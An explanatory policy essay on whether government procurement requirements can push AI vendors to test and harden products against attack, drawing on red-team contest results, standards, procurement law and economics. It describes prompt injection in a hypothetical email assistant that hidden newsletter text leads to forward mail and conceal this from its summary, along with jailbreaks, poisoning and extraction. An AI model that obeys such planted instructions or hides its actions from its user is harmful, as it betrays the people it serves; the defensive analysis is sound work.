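# Procurement requirements as a lever for adversarial robustness of AI

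## What adversarial robustness is and how buyers impose requirements

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. People can sometimes get today's systems to produce results that both the vendor and the customer meant to rule out, either by wording a request cleverly or by planting text where the system will read it. Vendors can make such attacks less likely to succeed by attacking their own products and fixing the weaknesses they find, but this takes time and money, and customers will not see the improvement in a sales demonstration.

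Purchase requirements are one way to give vendors an incentive to harden their AI products against attack. A purchase requirement is a condition that a product or its vendor must meet before a buyer will buy. It can come from a law, a policy, a call for bids or the contract itself. Governments have attached security conditions to purchases of ordinary software for decades. It is less clear whether such conditions lead AI vendors to test and harden their products or mostly to produce paperwork.

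A government agency might buy an email assistant that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The assistant reads employees' inboxes, summarises new mail, drafts replies, and can file or forward messages. An outsider then sends an employee what looks like a newsletter, but it includes instructions for the assistant, perhaps in white text on a white background, to forward all mail about an upcoming contract to an outside address and leave this out of its summary. If the attack works, the employee reads an ordinary summary and doesn't notice that the mail was forwarded.

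Researchers have studied very similar attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker could get a model inside an email program to forward messages to the attacker's inbox. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

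The underlying weakness is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text. Nothing in the format marks the employee's request as a command and the newsletter as material to read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. They list several defences for language models and conclude that none gives full protection.

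### Reliability and server security are different things

Buyers often ask for reliability and get it, and may think this also covers attacks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI risk management framework, uses a standard definition of a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The email assistant is reliable if it handles a normal week's mail. A buyer could extend the conditions to include broken attachments or a sudden flood of messages and still not account for an attacker.

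Even if the assistant mishandles only one ordinary message in 100,000, it may be easy to attack. That error rate covers only messages that nobody designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how hard it is to find a wording that the assistant mishandles. An attacker who finds one will send it every time.

Server security is the other common substitute for adversarial robustness. Even if the agency's assistant runs on a perfectly secured cloud, with encrypted storage, up-to-date software and no intruders, the newsletter attack can succeed because it requires no break-in. The mail server delivers the newsletter like any other message, the assistant reads it because reading mail is its job, and the forwarding uses permissions that the agency granted. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on hosting platforms to conventional cybersecurity, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both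 kinds of attack. An agency needs both protections, since buying one does not provide the other.

### The main kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Five classes of attack matter most to a buyer.

Evasion means altering an input so that a model misinterprets it. Changes to a stop sign have led vision systems to classify it as a speed limit sign, and a scammer might adjust the wording of a fraudulent email until the assistant classifies it as harmless. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts material into a developer's training data or tampers with the model itself, for instance so that a rare phrase in an email later triggers behaviour the attacker chose. Prompt injection, as in the newsletter example, hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web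 page or an email, so that the model acts against its user's interests. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, as when an employee persuades the assistant to draft a convincing fraud. Extraction obtains information that someone wanted to keep private, such as passages of training data, the contents of connected files, or details of the model's design and parameters.

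Terminology varies slightly. In the taxonomy, "prompt injection" also covers instructions that users type themselves, and hidden instructions are called "indirect prompt injection".

### Red teaming and the attack success rate

The usual way to find such weaknesses is red teaming, or testing a system by having people or programs attack it. A red team for the email assistant would set up dummy mailboxes and send them hostile messages, changing the wording after each failed attempt. Programs can do much of this work. In one common arrangement, one model writes attacks, the target model responds, and a third model judges whether each attack worked.

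The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that succeed. Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and with government institutes from the US and the UK. An attempt had to meet one or two conditions to count as a success. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had carried out the harmful action, and a scoring prompt then rated whether its reply to the user hid what had happened. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

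The attackers could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more help than a stranger sending an attack in a newsletter would have. But even a 0.5% success rate over about 12,000 attempts means around 60 working attacks. Participants could also test attacks privately before submitting them for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submissions raises the overall success rate from about 3% to about 13%.

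Buyers cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a scientific reasoning test and resistance to attack, and they tested so few models that the link could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar reasoning scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A model's family and its training seemed to matter more than its reasoning score.

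Robustness also depends on who attacks and how hard they try. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack when it fails. Such attacks have got past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. Attackers can also practise on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks developed this way also work on closed models.

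### Why the definition matters

A buyer who asks for a "robust" system may not be asking for adversarial robustness. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells US military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is robust, among other qualities. It defines robustness, without mentioning adversaries, as the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.

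This wording closely follows a 2022 international standard that NIST also quotes in its risk framework. The framework puts robustness under "valid and reliable" and attacks such as data poisoning under "secure and resilient". A draft standard on neural networks from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, cites another standard that treats robustness as part of reliability. People who study attacks on AI use the word differently. In the NIST taxonomy, robustness is the ability to withstand attacks, so NIST's own publications contain both meanings.

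The email assistant's vendor could feed it misspelled messages, corrupted attachments and mail in twelve languages, show that the summaries stay accurate, and truthfully call the product robust in the memorandum's sense without anyone having tried a hidden instruction. The agency's lawyers might reply that an attack is one of the "variety of circumstances", and the memorandum does refer to adversaries and red-team exercises in other provisions. But it would be better to settle whether attacks count before signing the contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's framework to become contract requirements, which could well include a loose definition of robustness.

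The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense act, uses tighter language. It orders the Department of Defense to write a security policy for AI that addresses prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and model tampering by name. A vendor could not meet a requirement drawn from that list by testing its model only on misspelled emails.

### How a requirement enters a purchase

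The requirement begins when an agency works out what it needs. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, describes the steps for most US civilian purchases. A team from different offices lists the likely risks and helps shape the purchase. The agency then surveys the market and, where feasible, has vendors demonstrate their products in conditions close to real use. At this stage, the agency could put a hostile newsletter in the demonstration mailbox.

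The next step is the tender, the published invitation to bid. The buyer can make resistance to attack a mandatory condition, and reject any bid that fails it, or an evaluation criterion, which earns points alongside price and features. An evaluation criterion is weaker, because if resistance to prompt injection is worth five points in a hundred, a vendor whose assistant is vulnerable can make up the lost points by cutting its price.

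The buyer then has to write the vendor's bid promises into the contract, normally as a clause. Standard clauses save each agency from drafting its own. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, proposed one in early 2026, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would require contracting officers to insert the same text in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities, so a provision on attacks in such a clause would apply to many vendors at once.

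The company that sells the email assistant may not have trained the model inside it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that with generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. The agency has no contract with the model's developer, but its requirement can reach the developer through a flow-down, a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its suppliers. Flow-downs work less well if the contractor downloaded an open-weight model for free, because there may be no supplier to bind.

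At acceptance, the agency checks the delivered assistant against the contract before using it. A US agency must also grant an authorization to operate, its formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system. Renewal is the last point of control. For AI it may deserve more attention than it gets, because a vendor can replace the underlying model midway through a contract, and the original test results then no longer describe the product in use. The OMB memorandum applies to new tenders, renewals and extensions from the end of September 2025, but it exempts common commercial products in which AI is only an embedded feature. It would probably cover an email assistant sold separately, but might not cover the same function inside an ordinary email program.

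If the vendor hardens its model to satisfy the agency and sells that same model to everyone else, its other customers also get the improvement. Much of the interest in purchase requirements comes from this effect, called spillover.

### Four forms of requirement

How much the agency learns about its assistant depends largely on what the vendor has to produce.

The lightest demand a buyer can make is an attestation, a signed statement from the vendor that it meets a requirement. The email assistant's vendor might attest that it red-teams every new version for prompt injection and fixes serious findings before release. An attestation is quick and cheap, and can cover a whole product line. But this one describes the vendor's process, and a vendor could follow that process faithfully and still ship an assistant that obeys one hidden instruction in ten.

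With certification, a body other than the vendor states that a product or organisation meets a published standard. An assessor, the laboratory or firm that does the checking, might examine whether the assistant asks for confirmation before forwarding mail outside the agency, whether it logs its actions, and whether the vendor has tested it against hidden instructions. The vendor can then show the same certificate to every customer. The certificate's value depends on the standard and on which version of the product the assessor examined. A certificate for the cloud service the assistant runs on could be accurate but irrelevant to the newsletter attack.

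An agency can instead demand a measured test result. The contract might require that no more than 1% of 2,000 attempts by an outside red team using adaptive attacks cause the assistant to forward, delete or conceal mail. A figure like this describes the product's behaviour, which is what the agency cares about. But the requirement takes far more drafting, since the parties have to agree on what counts as an attempt and a success, how skilled the attackers must be, and which version of the assistant they attack.

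Finally, the vendor can let the buyer run its own tests. The vendor would supply a copy of the assistant connected to dummy mailboxes and let the agency's red team send it whatever they like, before the award and again after each change of model. The GSA's June 2026 draft contains a right of this kind. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the government could run unannounced automated assessments with its own benchmarks, which the contractor would not see in advance. That passage concerns ideological bias in AI outputs, but an agency could write a similar right for prompt injection, and a vendor would find it hard to tune its assistant to attacks it has never seen. The agency would need people who know how to attack a language model, and another clause requiring the vendor to fix what they find.

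## The case for using purchasing power to get AI tested against attack

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, makes the most direct case. Its *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for whoever won that year's presidential election, asks the new administration to require independent red teaming of high-risk AI systems before any executive agency acquires them, and again while agencies use them. The administration would announce the coming mandates within 100 days, order agencies to begin within six months, and write red teaming into every department's AI policy within a year. MITRE starts with purchases because the government already has "critical influence over private industry" through what it buys, and can use it immediately. MITRE says that red teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas tested, but do not make it safe.

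Matthew Schoemaker, a US Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached a similar view from the history of cybersecurity contracts. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) covers AI risks in general, of which attacks are only one. He wants the government to sort AI systems into risk categories and audit vendors only where the risk justifies the cost. He argues that the rules of the time treated a sorting arm on an assembly line the same as the seeker on a missile. He would also train contracting staff before the new rules take effect, use outside auditors but leave approval to officials, and require vendors to report incidents.

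Others have since taken up the idea. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, suggests that procurement rules could set minimum robustness thresholds. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists asks the Pentagon to standardise safety thresholds for its purchases and red-team models before deployment. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand as a way to enforce standards through the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes a general AI law. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, also calls for using federal purchasing power to secure safety standards.

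These people don't all want the same test. According to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to withhold contracts from developers whose models fail a security review. That review would test whether a model can help with cyberattacks and weapons, so a model could pass it and still obey an instruction hidden in a newsletter.

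Pieced together from these and older writers, the argument has four premises:

1. Buyers cannot see how well a product resists attack, so the market does not reward vendors who harden their products.
2. A large enough buyer can demand evidence.
3. Testing and hardening are mostly fixed costs, so a vendor that does the work for one customer will give the result to all of them.
4. Governments can issue and revise purchasing rules faster than legislatures can pass statutes.

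### Buyers cannot see security

Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* took this premise from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only lemons are on offer. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

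The same could happen to the agency shopping for an email assistant. One vendor spends heavily on attacking its own product, so it charges more. Its competitor skips this testing. In a demonstration both assistants summarise the mail equally well, so the agency buys the cheaper one. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, saw this happening with firewalls, where reviewers compared speed because it was easy to measure.

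AI buyers similarly have no standard way to evaluate the robustness of the models they procure, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). The paper reports differences between models as large as 45.8% versus 0% on its measure of harm under attack. Benchmarks published by vendors can overstate or understate a model's robustness.

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, agrees that buyers of security products can't tell how well they work, but thinks sellers can't either. The owner of a used car has learned about it by driving it, whereas the maker of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but not that it will stop a burglar. Hiring one burglar to test it would reveal little about the next. If neither side knows how good the product is, the seller has no hidden information for a buyer to demand. Grigg expects both sides to copy whatever passes for best practice,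 with little regard to whether it works.

Grigg is probably right about many AI vendors. A company that has never attacked its assistant doesn't know how often attacks succeed, but it could find out. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe showed large differences between models under the same rules. So Grigg's objection is an argument about what buyers should ask for. A signed attestation from a vendor that doesn't know the answer is worth little, whereas a required test produces information that neither side had. The burglar problem remains, though, because a test measures resistance only to the attackers who took part, and the next attacker may be better.

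The lemons argument is also a bit too pessimistic. Akerlof expected brand names, guarantees and certification to appear where buyers cannot judge quality, and a large AI developer has a brand to protect. Several developers took part in the contest. The argument seems stronger for a small, little-known company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model.

### A large buyer can demand evidence

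A dental practice that asks a software company for its red-team report will probably get only marketing material. The US government, by contrast, awards over $760 billion in contracts a year, by Schoemaker's figures, and its suppliers include Microsoft and Google. Unlike an ordinary customer, it also writes the rules and controls access to federal business, as Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. She thinks a preference in scoring bids can at first be even more powerful than a mandatory condition, because vendors adjust to it before anyone has announced a mandate.

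The $760 billion figure makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Only $3.3 billion of awards went to AI capabilities in 2022, less than half of one percent. AI spending has surely grown since, and a vendor may also fear losing its other federal sales, but most of the $760 billion buys things unrelated to language models.

A more serious problem is that an agency can demand evidence without being able to judge it. Tillipman writes that agencies generally lack the expertise and test environments to assess an advanced model's cyber capabilities, and judging its resistance to attack takes much the same resources. The Pentagon is about as powerful a buyer as exists, and it set explicit conditions for ordinary cybersecurity, but the results are discouraging. It first let contractors attest to their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many required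 controls, including some of the most basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers that Schoemaker cites, 70% claimed compliance on the strength of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The Pentagon had made its rules mandatory by 2017 but did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020.

Supporters reply that agencies should pool the expertise. Schoemaker argues that outside auditors have worked well for cloud services, where they examine one product at a time, and could do the same for AI. Tillipman proposes that a central public body publish the assessment methods and accredit the assessors. She suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST office that had reported more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026.

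Outside assessment makes the demand more credible but also more expensive. The Pentagon estimated that a self-assessment costs a supplier about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification, which is why Schoemaker wants audits only for the riskier systems. Those figures are for conventional security controls, and a skilled red team could cost far more. Anderson warned that vendors who pay their own assessors will look for the most lenient one. MITRE asks for independent testers but doesn't say who should pay them.

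### Hardening for one customer can reach the others

Anderson notes that information technology has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, so the first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies very little. Some hardening has the same cost structure. If the assistant's developer collects thousands of hidden instructions and trains its model to ignore them, it pays for this once. Keeping a weaker model for its other customers would mean maintaining two models.

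Schoemaker says companies often use practices developed for government contracts in their commercial business too. Tillipman gives the example of federal accessibility rules, which led vendors to make their ordinary products accessible because separate federal and commercial lines cost more.

Anderson's paper also contains a good objection. Software companies like to charge different customers different prices, often by selling one program with some features switched off in the cheaper version. A vendor could do the same with security and sell a hardened "government edition" at a premium.

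Some of the costs also grow with use. A second model that checks each incoming email for hidden instructions uses computing power on every email. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* describes a trade-off between robust defences that need a lot of computation and lighter ones that cover fewer attacks. A vendor might well run the expensive filter for the agency, whose contract requires it, and leave it off for customers on the free plan.

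If a vendor changes the model itself to meet an agency's requirements, its other customers could plausibly benefit too. This is much less likely with filters, restricted permissions and confirmation prompts, which a vendor can switch on for one customer at a time. An agency that wants other customers to benefit might therefore want to test the model with the agency's special filters turned off, as well as the complete product.

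### Evidence from green buildings in California

Few researchers have measured whether government purchasing rules change what private buyers do. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for green design. They examined whether private developers, who were not bound by these policies, also registered more buildings for LEED certification.

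Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopting cities with 180 similar cities that had no policy, based on population and the local share of Toyota Priuses, a sign of environmental taste. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match. From 2001 to 2008, adopting cities gained about 2.1 more private registrations than their matches for each year since adoption, which they estimate is a 30% increase.

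Private registrations in cities that merely bordered an adopter were about 12% higher than in a separate set of matched cities. An adopting city might also have given green projects faster permits, but its neighbours had no such reason to, so faster permits are less likely to explain their higher registrations.

The results are less certain when the researchers compare trends within each city before and after adoption. Adopting cities still show an estimated increase, but it is no longer statistically significant. The estimated increase in neighbouring cities, where the sample is larger, is significant.

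Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the standard, while architects and contractors were waiting for customers. The city's own projects gave these professionals a reason to learn the standard, and private developers could then hire them. One would expect a larger effect in greener cities if the policies had mainly raised awareness, or in small markets if they had mainly pushed down prices, but the effect was no larger in either.

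The California result applies only partly to AI. A green library does nothing to the office block next door, whereas an AI vendor can serve the same hardened model to both. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether vendors will share improvements among customers. It is better evidence that a government requirement could create work for red teams and establish a familiar test that private companies then ask for themselves. Like green building in its early days, AI testing has no settled standard for buyers to point to.

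The comparison is less favourable in other respects. The paper cautions against applying its findings where government is a small customer, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standard is mature. It cites an estimate that government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and government's share of the AI market is likely to be much lower. Several studies also found that certified buildings earned rents 3 to 5% higher, but an AI vendor could hope for a similar premium only if customers came to trust the certificate.

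Simcoe and Toffel counted LEED registrations rather than energy saved, and LEED scores depend more on a building's design than on its energy consumption. The equivalent for AI would be to count red-team certificates without checking whether attacks had become harder. Simcoe and Toffel also raise the possibility that a sharp cutoff could worsen the performance of the best suppliers, because those who would have exceeded it do only enough to pass. If a contract allows a 1% attack success rate, a vendor that could reach 0.2% may stop at 1%.

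### Purchasing rules can move faster than statutes

An agency can add a condition to its next tender without waiting for a legislature. Tillipman traces how this works across government: the president signs an order, OMB turns it into guidance, and agencies write the guidance into contracts, sometimes through interim measures that take effect before the formal regulations change. By 2026, an order against what the administration calls "woke AI" had become an Energy Department contract clause this way, without Congress passing a law. The clause binds subcontractors at every tier.

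The same system can also be very slow. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security, grew out of an information-control programme that began with an executive order in 2010. Industry objections narrowed and delayed it for years. One revision cut the number of vendors that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085, according to Schoemaker. Rules seem most likely to come quickly when they cost vendors little, and serious adversarial testing is expensive.

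Officials can issue procurement rules quickly, but they can also withdraw them quickly. In 2024 OMB encouraged agencies to ask AI vendors for red-teaming results, as HackerOne's *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming* reported with approval (HackerOne sells red teaming). By April 2025 OMB had replaced its 2024 procurement memo, according to the training company AI CERTs. A vendor deciding whether to build a permanent red team would reasonably ask whether the next requirement will last longer.

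Procurement requirements can also weaken safety. In *Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, McSherry (2026) objects that draft GSA rules would limit the safeguards AI companies could keep in place. An administration that dislikes a safeguard can use its contracts to remove it as quickly as it could add one, and also without a vote.

Tillipman is more optimistic and expects federal risk frameworks to outlast the administrations that create them. Her example is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which began as OMB guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies before Congress wrote it into law. By that reasoning, purchasing rules are a good way to start while Congress is undecided, but vendors would have more reason to invest once Congress had acted.

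## The case against relying on purchase requirements

Ross Anderson, whose 2001 paper explains why buyers cannot judge security for themselves, also harshly criticized the certificates they rely on instead. He thought vendors work on whatever wins the sale, which is often a document. Procurement lawyers worry that contracts are a bad place to make public rules. Vendors complain that requirements raise prices and shut out small companies.

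### Vendors can optimise for the certificate

According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, American standards required high-security locks to resist picking for a set time. The standards did not mention bumping, in which a burglar inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer until the pins jump into line. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open with tricks like this. Anderson and Fuloria say the lock makers had in effect written the standards, and had tested against threats they could handle fairly easily.

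The same thing could happen if the email assistant's contract required it to resist a published set of 500 hidden instructions. The vendor could train the model to ignore all 500 and then report a perfect score. An attacker could then write a hidden instruction in another language or put it in a calendar invitation. The agency would know only that the assistant resists the 500 published instructions, which attackers have good reason to avoid.

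A certificate can also cover the wrong part of a product. IBM's 4758, a device that protects cryptographic keys, was the first to reach the top level of a US federal standard for such equipment. Anderson and his colleagues found that they could extract keys by attacking the software that ran on it. Most of IBM's customers did not know that the rating covered only the hardware. An agency would make a similar mistake if it accepted a red-team report that covered only a language model and then connected that model to its mail, calendar and files.

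Worse, a certificate may appeal most to undeserving vendors. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman examined websites that carried a seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme for certifying trustworthy sites. Moore reports in *Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that 5.4% of sites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. For a bad site, buying the seal was cheaper than cleaning up. Anderson and Fuloria conclude from this that a certificate is informative only if it costs a good vendor less to obtain than a bad one. Attestations meet this condition poorly because, apart from the legal risk of lying, signing one costs every vendor the same.

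The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has reached a similar view of attestations for ordinary software. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) cancelled a Biden-era policy that made agencies collect attestations, which are signed statements from vendors about how they develop their products. OMB wrote that the policy had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It offered no data for this, and new administrations often drop their predecessors' rules. It didn't replace the attestations with a government-wide test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), agencies may still ask for attestations if their own risk assessment supports it.

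Anderson and Fuloria also supply a reply, because they blame bad incentives more than certification itself. They were more hopeful about industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. The companies that buy these systems know their own plants well and face real liability if a saboteur gets in, so they have good reason to care whether a certificate covers the right attacks. Shell, for example, had agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing requirements and factory acceptance tests.

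It isn't clear how far this helps. The private certificates were new and covered only basic communication protocols, so Anderson and Fuloria were mostly predicting. ABB, which makes control systems, funded Fuloria's research. A government agency is also quite different from Shell, because if the assistant leaks mail about benefit claims, much of the harm falls on the claimants and probably no official suffers for it. Anderson and Fuloria themselves list government systems among the areas where incentives are poor.

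AI buyers can better answer the checklist objection by requiring evidence that is hard to fake. A vendor with a weak product can sign an attestation as easily as any other vendor, but its product will struggle to withstand two weeks of attacks from a skilled red team that changes its approach after each failure. The objection is therefore very strong against attestations and fixed public test sets, but weaker against adaptive tests by attackers the vendor did not choose.

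### Contracts are a poor substitute for law

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, thinks federal risk frameworks can outlast the presidents who create them, but she is much less hopeful about individual contracts. She argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the US has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which deals between the government and single vendors settle questions that Congress and the courts should decide.

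Contracts bind only the parties who sign them. If a company sells its email assistant to hospitals and law firms but never to an agency, federal procurement clauses don't apply to it, even if the assistant forwards patient records to a stranger. A statute could cover sales to both government and private customers.

The public may also not know what the parties agreed to. When OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026, it disclosed some of the contract's language but not what kind of contract it was. If the deal was an "other transaction" agreement, as much of the reporting suggested, it fell outside the government's main purchasing rulebook, and the parties had only the dispute procedures they had written into it. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive announced amended terms on social media. Tillipman objects that no formal legal or governance review drove the change.

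Contract terms can also change with the people in charge. OMB ended the attestation policy with a two-page memo. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department later excluded Anthropic, which had refused to drop some of its usage limits.

Tillipman's main examples concern surveillance and autonomous weapons, where the disputed terms restrain the government itself. She points out that a contractor who thinks the government has broken such a term must usually keep working and seek money later. This enforcement problem matters less for resistance to attack, because the agency wants the protection and can refuse to accept or renew a product that fails. Her points about who is bound and how long the terms last still apply in full.

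Supporters can answer that the largest contracts affect more than the parties that sign them. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its conditions can become de facto rules outside the military. GSA's purchasing vehicles handle tens of billions of dollars a year, and Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, thinks other agencies will probably use GSA's AI clause as a template.

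Some contract-making happens in public. GSA published two drafts of its clause in 2026, held a listening session and took two rounds of comments, the second of which drew more than 75 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Some of them had an effect. Tillipman had complained that a key phrase about government data had no definition and proposed a three-part test for it. Will (2026) reported in October, in *‘Hallelujah’*, that GSA then added a definition with nearly the same criteria. GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", a change Tillipman welcomed.

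Letting each administration change purchasing policy even has some merit. An essay in Lawfare raises the question of whether a future president should be able to drop xAI's technology if the company refused to support civil rights enforcement. Most people who dislike how one administration uses its buying power would probably still want the next one to have some of that power.

In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) makes a strong case against using purchases instead of legislation, but she doesn't think agencies should stop setting conditions. She concludes that the more serious failure is the government's inability to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI. Even with a good statute, an agency would still have to write a contract for its email assistant and check what it received. Her argument doesn't justify leaving the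 agency's mailboxes unprotected while Congress debates.

### Requirements cost money and may favour large vendors

Trade associations made the economic case in their comments on the GSA drafts. The comments mostly concern data ownership, ideological bias and foreign components, and the associations had reason to stress the clause's costs because their members would bear them. But several of their complaints would apply to almost any requirement for testing against attack.

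The Professional Services Council, which represents more than 400 government contractors, argued in March that the first draft took a "one-size-fits-all" approach, duplicated existing requirements and could limit agencies' access to commercial AI (PSC, 2026). In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, the Coalition for Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, warned that burdensome terms would drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". The draft also required 30 days' notice before material changes, but the Coalition pointed out that cloud providers update their models continuously and that contractors using those models often don't know when they change.

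The Coalition called the government's right to test with undisclosed benchmarks a "black box" in which contractors could fail on "criteria they were never given the opportunity to address". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, made the same complaint about the second draft. It said vendors would raise their prices to cover the risk of sudden termination.

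The association also acknowledged that, without secrecy, vendors might build a model to pass one specific test. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) argues that the government "should absolutely test what it purchases", but she wants defined criteria and a chance for vendors to fix what fails. At a minimum, the association asks for a high-level description of the tests at signing and a reasonable time to correct failures. An agency could grant both without revealing much. It could tell the email assistant's vendor which kinds of attack its red team will try, how many attempts it will make and what counts as a success, but keep the wording of the attacks secret.

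The association also found a problem with the June draft's definition of "LLM Developer," which included a party that tests a model. An outside security researcher hired to attack an unreleased model might then have had to take on the developer's obligations under the clause. The association feared that researchers would turn down such work, so a clause meant to make AI safer could have led to less red teaming.

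The company that sells an AI assistant often does not control the model inside it. The June draft let a contractor show due diligence either by passing the terms on to the model's developer or by getting the developer's attestation. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), neither would work, because the major developers offer "standardized, non-negotiable terms of service" and do not write attestations for individual customers. The developer also does not disclose its testing methods.

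Tillipman calls this a "David and Goliath problem". Her example is a company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Anthropic's Claude and must answer for Anthropic's compliance. If the company's certification turns out to be false, it may face triple damages under the False Claims Act, and a whistleblower would find it an easier target than the developer. Nvidia argued that the draft would shut open-weight models out of federal contracts because their publishers could not meet the terms.

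The Coalition suggested that contractors rely on documents developers already have, such as security certifications and FedRAMP papers. This would cost little, but those documents mostly cover server security, not resistance to hidden instructions. The Coalition's other suggestion is much better. GSA would negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and give contractors a list of approved companies to choose from. The demand would then come from a buyer with some bargaining power.

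**Small vendors.** A typical member of the Association for Competitive Technology has fewer than ten developers, no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer. The association cites a Pentagon estimate that a small company would pay more than $100,000 over three years for an outside assessment at the second level of the department's cybersecurity certification. Industry estimates for FedRAMP approval range from $250,000 to several million dollars. The association wrote that adding GSA's clause to such schemes would "price many small and micro businesses out of the federal LLM market entirely". Large incumbents can spread these costs over far more sales. None of the association's figures covers red teaming an AI product, so that extra cost is unknown.

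A purchase requirement can also prevent safety improvements from spreading to other customers, which is part of its appeal. The Coalition noted that the March draft gave the government exclusive ownership of improvements made for it, so a contractor that found a better way to make its AI safe could not use that method for other customers. The June draft still barred vendors from using government data to improve their commercial models. If an email containing a hidden instruction got past an agency's assistant, the vendor might not have been allowed to train its general model on that email. Agencies have good reasons to keep their email out of training data, but an agency that wants other customers to benefit would need to make an exception for attacks.

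Vendors and agencies may bypass a clause they dislike. At GSA's July listening session, Palantir's head of US government contracting said agencies might have to buy AI through other purchasing vehicles (FedScoop, 2026).

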